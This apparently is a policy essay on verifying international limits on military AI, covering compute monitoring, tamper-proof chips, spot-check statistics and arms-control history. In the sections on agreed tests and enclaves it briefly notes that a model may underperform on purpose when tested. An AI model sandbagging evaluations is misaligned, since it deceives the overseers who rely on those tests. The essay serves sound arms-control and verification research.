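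The INF Treaty had a similar difficulty. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that an AI model's code and parameters give off no comparable signal to show whether it would escalate a conflict.

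The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it is a mistake to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control, which suits missiles. Most proposals try to get around this by monitoring compute, because chips can at least be counted.

### Detecting a violation in time

Cold War negotiators accepted that some small violations might go undetected. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. A few extra missiles would hardly change a balance of thousands, and a large secret build-up would take years, leaving time to detect it.

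The IAEA applies a similar test to nuclear material. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month if the plutonium is already separated. If it is still in spent fuel, the goal is three months, because the state would need longer to turn it into a weapon.

For AI, B has to compare how long it needs to detect and respond to a violation with how long A needs to turn a model into something usable. Suppose A trains a forbidden model in 100 days and then spends 35 days searching B's warning software for flaws. B needs 60 days to review and repair the software once it has reason to worry.

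| What A does | Days until A has a working exploit | Latest time at which B can usefully find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model, then searches | 135 | Day 75 of the training |
| Searches with a model it already has | 35 | 25 days before the search begins |
| Keeps an exploit it found last year | 0 | Already too late |

In the first case, verification could work, but only if it is quick. If inspectors came every 90 days on a fixed schedule, A could start training just after a visit, and the next visit would come too late. If they came at unpredictable times, once every 90 days on average, they would have about a 57 per cent chance of arriving by day 75. Unpredictable visits averaging one a month would raise that chance to about 92 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the forbidden training when they see it.

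*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. Daley argues that if the monitors discover a run only after the model has been trained and copied, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

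### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each state would confidentially declare its large data centres and what it does with them. Baker's earlier review of nuclear treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), gives a precedent in which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

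B would then have to check that A's declared work is what A says it is, that this work follows the rules, that A does no large undeclared work in its known data centres, and that A has no large hidden data centres.

The plan describes six "layers", each of which could in principle check all four claims without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on each chip | Chips that a hostile owner cannot tamper with unnoticed |
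| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined, and software to interpret the data |
| Power and other physical sensors | How much work the chips do | Sensors, sealed enclosures and a trusted computing centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Safe ways to report, and protection from the state |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Access to the staff |
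| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts can reach | Little that large states do not already have |

The chip layer would give the clearest view. It relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key that A cannot read. The record might show, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and training data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let B test the model without seeing it. Both sides would encrypt their information and decrypt it only inside a program that both had examined. The program would report little more than a pass or a fail.

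Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private data analysis. But these features have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so states might have to replace millions of chips. By the paper's figures, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

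Separate devices avoid this problem because B does not have to trust A's chips. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with the job A declared. B could also ask a trusted computing centre to rerun randomly chosen parts of the job, such as part of a day's training, and check whether the results roughly match those A reported. A might be able to fake records that pass this check, so researchers would have to develop further tests.

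Power sensors would let B compare the jobs A declares with the work estimated from the sensor readings. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of that work, A has to explain the rest. But if the estimate could be off by, say, 3 per cent, the work of 3,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 could go undetected. The paper accepts that small uses of a model could be hidden this way.

To look for hidden data centres, B could track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would catch A if it moved many chips to a secret site, but it only works for chips that were in the system from the start or that inspectors found later.

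A's best strategy is to cheat where B is least likely to detect it. If B has a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, A will build a hidden one, and B's chance of catching A will be 30 per cent. Adding more checks at the declared sites would not raise that chance.

### How soon could inspectors start?

Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, which can often substitute for technology that nobody has built. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if A let them in. Later, servers around the world could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responded, but an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

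Scher and Thiergart favour using a FlexHEG, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, to check what the chip does. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip in response to tampering. In November 2024 they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. They expected most of the other mechanisms to need years of research.

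They also like a simpler method, which limits how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still generate text efficiently, but it could not exchange the much larger updates needed to help train a big model. The method would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to read any of A's code. However, it would not stop A's model from searching state B's warning software for flaws, because the model does that by generating text.

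*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise considers whistleblower programmes and interviews the closest to being ready. It expects that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. In October 2026, there was still no technology that could confidently verify that China had stopped developing AI, according to Jeremie Harris in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris's company, Gladstone AI, has assessed AI risks for the US government.

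Nuclear verification also took a long time to develop. Daley recounts that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the system for monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would be radically different after that long.

### What 300 spot checks can find

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but a random sample may be enough to detect cheating. Suppose A has declared a million chips and misuses 1 per cent of them. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that none of those is misused is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The result would be almost the same if A had ten million chips, because it depends on the share misused, not the total.

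| Share misused | Chips misused | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Random checks are therefore good at catching large violations but poor at catching small ones. A hundred chips could be enough to search B's software for flaws, and a violation of that size would be in the last row.

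The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise misuse when they see it. If they recognise it only one time in ten, a 1 per cent violation is as hard to find as a 0.1 per cent violation with perfect checks. The effect is the same if A misuses the chips one day in ten and inspectors see only what is running when they arrive. Tamper-proof records would help inspectors catch this intermittent misuse by showing what each chip had been doing before they arrived.

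If inspectors cannot tell the forbidden work from permitted work, they have no chance of catching A, however many chips they check. They also have no chance if A does the work at an undeclared site, because their sample includes none of that site's chips.

Inspectors can also flag compliant chips by mistake. If they do this for one compliant chip in a hundred, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, roughly as many as the violations they would find if A misused 1 per cent of its chips.

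### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides did not agree, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

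Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible but depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which opponents will treat every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

Panda and McKeon warn against this kind of worst-case thinking. They observe that governments find it harder to dismiss the worst case when a technology could do more harm, which is why American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. They also argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

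A modest chance of detection can be enough to stop A from cheating. Let *G* be what A gains if it cheats successfully and *L* what it loses if B catches it. Cheating is a bad bet for A when the chance of detection is greater than

G / (G + L).

If A would lose three times as much as it could gain, B needs only a better than 25 per cent chance of catching A to deter it. The 300 checks in the second row of the table would just achieve this. But A must expect to suffer the loss, *L*, if it is caught. If B would only complain, even a 95 per cent chance of detection might not deter A.

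Panda and McKeon's warning is most convincing for large training runs, where the worst case requires A to hide thousands of chips and many people for months. It is less convincing for software exploits, because A can develop them without an elaborate scheme, using a hundred ordinary chips and a model it already owns. B could reasonably accept imperfect checks in an agreement on large training runs, as long as it did not believe the agreement protected its warning network.

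### What monitoring compute would miss

If A found an exploit before the agreement took effect, A can keep it as a file on a disk without using any AI chips. B could inspect every data centre in A's country and still learn nothing about the exploit.

Small specialised models would also escape an agreement. A model that picks out missile launchers in radar images, or a submarine's noise in recordings of the sea, may need far fewer chips than a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists limits on military models as one possible use of its system but notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. States could lower the threshold to include these models, but inspectors would have to monitor much smaller computing centres and perhaps consumer hardware.

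Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years A can train with 1,250 chips a model that once took 10,000. The parties could lower the limit to match, but then inspectors would be looking for 1,250 chips in a million, and their 300 checks would have only a 31 per cent chance of finding one. A can also make a finished model more capable without retraining it, by letting it reason for longer about each problem. Daley concludes that a limit on compute governs "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

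*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that states probably cannot indefinitely prevent any particular ability from spreading. Verification would give them time to understand the newest models and use them for defence before others catch up. B would benefit if it used that time to repair its software.

Military research on permitted compute is the hardest case to verify. Suppose states A and B use the same commercial operating system in their military networks, and A uses its model to look for flaws in that system. A can truthfully say it is protecting its own computers, but every flaw it finds is also a flaw in B's. An inspector who read every prompt and answer would see legitimate defensive work. A rule could require A to report the flaws to the software's maker, but nobody could be sure A had reported them all.

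Stricter control over the models themselves might close part of the gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. The chip features and network taps might also show that a frontier model runs only on monitored machines. Both ideas work only if A accepts the controls before it makes any secret copies.

With all of this in place, B could learn that A had trained a powerful model. Agreed tests could give B some idea of what the model could do, but the results would be uncertain because a model may perform below its full ability when tested. B would still not know what A had made with the model or whether A's code was already in B's network.

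An agreement could do more to limit the visible hardware that a disarming strike needs, such as interceptors in orbit. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and each side monitored the other by national technical means. A similar limit today would not require inspecting AI models, but it would not cover the exploits and analysis software that are easiest to hide.

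### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) rates how intensive the verification of different agreements is. It gives the convention 18.82, compared with 58.69 for START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces.

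Shortly before the convention took effect, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, said it grew to about 40 sites and more than 30,000 employees. He also said its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order to mobilise. The army also had its own laboratories.

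Biotechnology is hard to police for much the same reason as AI. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but the pictures did not establish what was growing inside.

Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. The first senior insider to reveal the programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

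This raises doubts about relying on insiders, but it does not show that a treaty with inspections would have failed, because there were no inspectors. If Biopreparat employed 15,000 people on average over those years, half of its reported peak, one senior defector came forward in about 200,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a team of 50 people working for a year on exploits against B's warning network would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing a senior defector. The comparison is crude because many Biopreparat employees knew only their own part of the work, and the Soviet Union made it very hard to leave. A protected whistleblower programme could do much better, but a state that meant to cheat would have a strong incentive to undermine it.

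Even after Britain and the United States learned the truth, the programme did not end immediately. Their leaders first raised it with Moscow in private, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where staff gave evasive answers and appeared to have removed equipment. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to further visits. The experts saw more of the civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories.

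## Why might states refuse inspections that would settle the question?

A state that keeps inspectors out, as Russia did at its military laboratories, looks guilty. Iraq looked guilty in the late 1990s too, although it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly because it feared what else they would learn. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To rule out secret weapons, inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the old programmes and also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

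Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or to arm. They argue that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always find a deal that suited both, however tempting it was to cheat. Each would avoid the cost of an arms race, and the deal would leave neither weaker.

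### How much access can both sides accept?

The dispute over the island, which is worth 100, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose A promises not to build its hidden capability, and B sends inspectors to check. A could instead shut the inspectors out, build the capability for 20 and fight a war worth 70 to it, so it needs at least 50 from any deal. B could use what its inspectors learned to attack A. A war at even odds is worth 40 to B, and each extra percentage point in its chance of winning adds 1. A deal has to divide the 100 so that each side gets at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Suppose also that B again needs at least a 25 per cent chance of catching A to deter it from cheating.

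| Inspections | Chance of catching A | B's chance of winning a war | What A and B need in total | Does a deal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 50 + 40 = 90 | No, A would cheat |
| One declared site | 30% | 55% | 50 + 45 = 95 | Yes |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 65% | 50 + 55 = 105 | No, the inspections reveal too much |

If B learned enough from visiting the one declared site to raise its chance of winning to 62 per cent, the total would be 102, and no level of inspection in the table would work. The numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman's model has the same two conditions.

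The great powers faced this problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. B might refuse inspections for a similar reason if it knew its warning network was in poor condition.

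The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to limit what inspections would reveal. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its armed forces had exaggerated the danger of inspections, partly to hide their incompetence.

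Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes it plausible that the trade-off is common, but the cases do not show how many agreements failed because of it. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to know, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

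### Is AI one of the worst cases?

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe used two properties to examine which technologies make the trade-off worse. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look shows them many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

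| | Few uses | Used throughout the forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreement possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with close inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: a "dead zone" |

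Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies used as weapons or to deliver them. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they count its lack of workable verification as support for their theory.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems can run similar code on the same chips, and inspectors who examined them could also learn about other weapons and commercial products. State A's data centre might hold a bank's records, a drug company's research and the navy's sonar analysis.

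Large AI projects are easier to recognise than this suggests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But these classifiers only distinguished AI training from other computing, not training for military use from training for civilian use, and researchers have not systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. They would help B enforce a limit on all large training runs, but not one that applied only to military runs.

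Vaynman and Volpe's placement of AI is also a forecast. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and communications, and by that rule they might have left out much of AI. Some military uses are much narrower than AI as a whole. For example, few organisations other than navies need a model that recognises missile submarines.

A technology can also move from one group to another. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and warheads. By the early 1970s, it kept its long-range missiles in silos and launched satellites on larger rockets from well-known sites. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also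 sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile agreement of 1972 to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, but the two explanations suggest different remedies for AI. If the main obstacle is poor monitoring, better sensors could make an agreement possible. If the problem is that military and civilian AI are mixed, states would have to separate them, for example by giving the armed forces their own data centres. Separation would make B's inspections less dangerous to A's companies, but would put more of A's military secrets in one place.

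### Why A cannot simply declare an exploit

A state that declares 100 missiles and lets a rival count them still has 100 missiles afterwards. But if it declares 30 exploits in enough detail for the rival to check them, the rival can fix all 30 flaws, so an honest declaration amounts to disarmament. In Coe and Vaynman's cases, the danger was that inspectors would see other secrets near the weapons, whereas with exploits the danger comes from showing them the weapons themselves.

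A ban on exploits would make this the purpose of a declaration, but neither side could tell whether the other had declared everything. If A declares all 30 of its exploits and B declares only 3 of its 30, the two declarations look equally honest, and B ends up with the only working exploits. Deleting the files in front of an inspector would prove little, since A could have copies and its staff would remember the flaws.

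If state A declared only how many exploits it had, state B could not check the number but would have to take it seriously. Even without details, B would probably start looking for the software flaws behind them. A method of tracking submarines by their machinery noise is easier to declare because B could not counter it quickly, but A would still give up the method's future value.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out part of this difficulty by assuming that a state which arms successfully reveals this at once to use its new strength in bargaining. Suppose A's secret project has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding this year, and B has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the work. In the model, B learns of the cheating if the project succeeds, or if it fails and B detects it, which gives a chance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent. If A would instead hide a success, the chance is only 30 per cent.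 If the project succeeds, the chance may be close to zero next year, because A has finished the work and B has nothing left to detect.

### Machines in place of inspectors

A neutral monitor could see everything and tell B only whether A was keeping the agreement. But B would have to trust the monitor to report violations, and A would have to trust that B's spies had not infiltrated it. The UN inspections in Iraq did not meet the second condition. Several proposals would therefore use a machine as the monitor. Even if this is feasible, states may still object on grounds of sovereignty, which Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out of their assessment of chip monitoring.

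The most ambitious proposal is a detailed version of the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the secure processor that Scher and Thiergart favour. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything entering or leaving the chip. The second processors could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount or any of the code. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the key used to sign these statements, so it could no longer provide evidence of how the chip was used.

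Both sides would have to trust the device instead of each other's inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes making its design public, because a state could hide weaknesses in a secret one. Even published designs can arouse suspicion. For example, some people have speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If A and B could not agree on one processor, each could supply its own, and the chip would lock down whenever the two processors gave different results.

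Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If the attacker had altered 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. One compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the monitored system.

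FlexHEGs would still need inspectors, at least at first. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a register of the devices and having inspectors visit some at random to look for tampering. If A used the chips in a military data centre, it would have to reveal the centre's location and let foreign inspectors in.

A could also use its AI to look for flaws in the FlexHEG. If A found one and kept it secret, its chips might report compliance while breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if the devices automatically block forbidden work, because B's chips would still be bound by the rules after B discovered the cheating. If the devices only reported on the work, B could abandon the limits immediately.

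Much of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure meter that counts a chip's calculations. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to come into use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are for debugging and would be the weakest option against a hostile owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding devices to existing chips, which could shorten the wait. Ansari thinks states should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because no device can be completely tamper-proof.

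### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Confidential Computing relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If B tested A's model in one, the test would prove that a particular program produced the score when run on the model A supplied. Both sides would have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection against physical attack.

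In April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, the enclaves in AI chips could not yet handle work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues also warn that A could train a model to do badly on the test. To check for this, B might need to see much more of the training, which the enclave was supposed to avoid.

An enclave could in principle test A's exploits against B's warning software and report whether any worked, without showing either side the other's files. The answer would be correct for the files A had supplied, but A could leave out the one exploit it wanted to keep.

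A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of protected hardware. It lets A convince B that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. B would not need to trust A's chips but would still need evidence that the computation involved the model A really uses. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the computation itself, so the method is impractical for training a frontier model. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviews.

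A cheaper technique uses cryptographic fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file. B cannot reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, but if A later shows B the file, B can check that A has not changed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this technique to the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. This would give B evidence of how A had used the chips, but the paper does not address which uses an agreement should allow or how to check that the declared uses comply.

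| Method | What it could prove | What the parties must trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Sealed chips stayed within an agreed limit | The design, the factories and the enclosure | Designs, but no working secure meter |
| Secure enclave | An agreed test gave a certain score on the model supplied | The manufacturer and the chip's protection | On sale, with known weaknesses |
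| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation gave a stated result | The mathematics, and that A used the right model | Too slow for frontier training |
| Fingerprints | A's records match the data that passed through known chips | The recording equipment | Research |

Fingerprints could also reduce what a state loses by declaring its exploits. A could give B a fingerprint of each exploit now and reveal the exploit itself three years later. If each exploit had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, only about one in eight would still work by then, so A would lose little. B could confirm that A had held those exploits for three years, but B would be exposed to them in the meantime and still could not tell whether A had fingerprinted every exploit it had.

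### Could a chip check a promise not to undermine deterrence?

Aarne and Petrie describe a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise that a state's AI work will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They think a treaty could restrict some foreseeable threats, such as advanced missile defences, without special chips. Unforeseen threats would be much harder to rule out, because one state might have to monitor another's entire research system. They suggest this could become less impossible if AI systems on FlexHEG chips did most of the research, but they still expect it to be intrusive and extremely challenging.

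A chip can only check rules about the data and calculations that pass through it, so A and B would have to turn the promise into narrower rules.

| Rule | Could a chip check it? | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model above a compute limit | Yes, with a secure meter | Small specialised models and older models escape |
| Train no model that scores too well at finding software flaws | Partly | The model may hide its ability, and A loses a tool for defending itself |
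| Do not analyse recordings of submarines | Only if it recognises the recordings | A can disguise the data, or claim to be studying its own submarines |
| Do not search B's warning software for flaws | Only if it recognises the software | A can alter the code slightly or study a commercial program that B also uses |
| Do not undermine B's deterrent | No | The answer depends on facts outside the chip |

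The number of submarines B has at sea is one such fact. A tracking method that would probably let A disarm a fleet with one submarine at sea could easily miss one of nine, but the chip would perform the same analysis in both cases. The chip also cannot detect whether B has mobile missiles, or whether A's leaders trust the analysis enough to risk a war. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could even detect whether it was controlling a drone, much less whether the drone carried parcels or bombs.

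More specific rules would be easier for the chip to apply, but they would reveal information about B. If B asked for a ban on studying a particular radar program, it would tell A which program it was worried about. B could supply a fingerprint of the program instead of naming it, but the fingerprint would no longer match if A changed a single character.

A and B could let an AI model inside the enclosure read each job and judge its purpose. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar idea for drones, which might learn to refuse offensive missions, and call it one of their most speculative ideas. Suppose the model reviewed a million jobs a day, of which ten were forbidden. If it caught 90 per cent of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Someone would have to investigate the alarms, and A would have to show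 that person the work it had wanted to keep secret.

Even if a chip can check compliance with a rule, the rule may not protect the state that relies on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state could confirm that a model met a technical limit without knowing whether the limit addressed the danger.

The two sides would also want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect a state that leads in AI to prefer a promise about deterrents, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. A state that is behind may prefer a limit on everyone's overall AI capability. If it accepted the narrower promise and an unforeseen threat appeared ten years later, it might be too weak to demand anything more. Chips could be used to verify a limit on training compute much more easily than a promise about deterrents, but the leading state would have to give up part of its advantage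 to accept such a limit.

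## What can states do about capabilities they cannot see?

If state A leads in AI and refuses to limit its compute, state B can still make its own forces harder to disarm. B can do this without A's consent and without knowing how A would try to disarm them. Agreements and promises depend more on what each side can find out about the other.

| Measure | What B has to know | What A has to believe |
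|---|---|---|
| Sturdier forces and communications | Its own weaknesses | Enough of B's weapons would survive |
| Limits on visible hardware | How many interceptors, satellites or drones A has | Building more would bring a costly response |
| Rules of conduct | Whether A has broken them | B might find out, or the rule is worth keeping anyway |
| Reassurance | What A would do with a large advantage | B would attack or arm if it stayed afraid |

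### Backup forces and backup links

B gains a good deal from keeping more than one kind of force, because a method that finds submarines does not work against silos. Suppose A has a 73.5 per cent chance of destroying all six of B's submarines at sea. If B also has mobile launchers, and A has an 80 per cent chance of destroying all of those by a separate method, A's chance of destroying both forces is about 59 per cent.

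Backup communications are harder to get right, because B wants its real orders to arrive and forged ones to fail. Suppose that A has an 80 per cent chance of blocking any one link and a 1 per cent chance of sending a forged launch order through it, and that the links fail independently.

| B's arrangement | A blocks a real order | A gets a forged order accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 80% | 1% |
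| Three links, any one is enough | 51% | 3% |
| Three links, two must agree | 90% | 0.03% |

Adding links helps B retaliate only if any one of them is enough to carry the order, but accepting an order from a single link makes forgery easier. If B requires two links to agree, forgery becomes very unlikely, but A can stop a real order more easily than if B had only one link. The calculation also assumes that the links have nothing in common. If all three run the same software and A's method exploits a flaw in it, A may block all three as easily as one. B therefore needs links that differ in design, which costs more than buying the same equipment three times.

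B could also build more weapons. Pimpale expects this to work in the short term, because A would have to expand its own forces until it was sure it could destroy B's new weapons too. But AI could make each new silo cost B more than A spends to neutralise it.

These improvements protect B in a war even if A doesn't know about them, but A must know about them for them to prevent one. In the island dispute, the two sides fight if A is 90 per cent confident in its method and B suspects nothing. If A learns that B has a working backup and A's confidence falls to 50 per cent, they can settle. B could announce, without describing the backup, that it had tested its forces with the main network switched off.

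### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

Older reviews may have assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central to decisions. The organisation doubts that these assumptions still hold. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which all influence what leaders believe during a crisis. The organisation considers a "human in the loop" insufficient because a president may make the final decision and still depend on an AI system's account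 of events, or have too little time for any alternative. It also observes that people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

Reviewers could test whether state B is vulnerable to state A's secret method without knowing that the method exists. In an exercise, they could delay the sensor reports by ten minutes and see whether anyone noticed. If nobody did, B would know that it needed an independent way to check the time of each report. The reviewers would not need to know whether A, another state or a faulty cable might cause such a delay.

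However, reviewers told only to prevent unauthorised use would favour requiring two links to agree, because that arrangement is the hardest to deceive, even though it is also the easiest to block. To protect retaliation as well, they would have to consider the risks of deception and blocking together. Their findings would list B's weaknesses, so B could tell A that the review had taken place but could not safely publish the results. A would have to judge how thorough the review was without seeing them.

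### Limits on interceptors, satellites and drones

A cap on visible hardware can protect B even if A's most important capability remains secret. Suppose A's secret tracking method again gives it a 95 per cent chance against each of B's six submarines, which leaves a 26.5 per cent chance that at least one survives. If A also has enough interceptors to stop every missile from one submarine, B can retaliate only if two or more survive, which has about a 3.3 per cent chance of happening. A cap on interceptors would keep the chance that B can retaliate at 26.5 per cent, and B would not need to know about the tracking method.

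Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the compute a state uses for military research. Compute would be the hardest of these to check. B could count some kinds of physical equipment more easily than others, and A would have other uses for all of them.

| Hardware | How B could count it | What else A uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Track the satellites that carry them | Defence against a small attack |
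| Radar and laser satellites | Track them, though their exact abilities are harder to judge | Ordinary reconnaissance, and checking whether others keep treaties |
| Underwater drones | Watch ports and shipyards, and miss many | Clearing mines, surveying the seabed |

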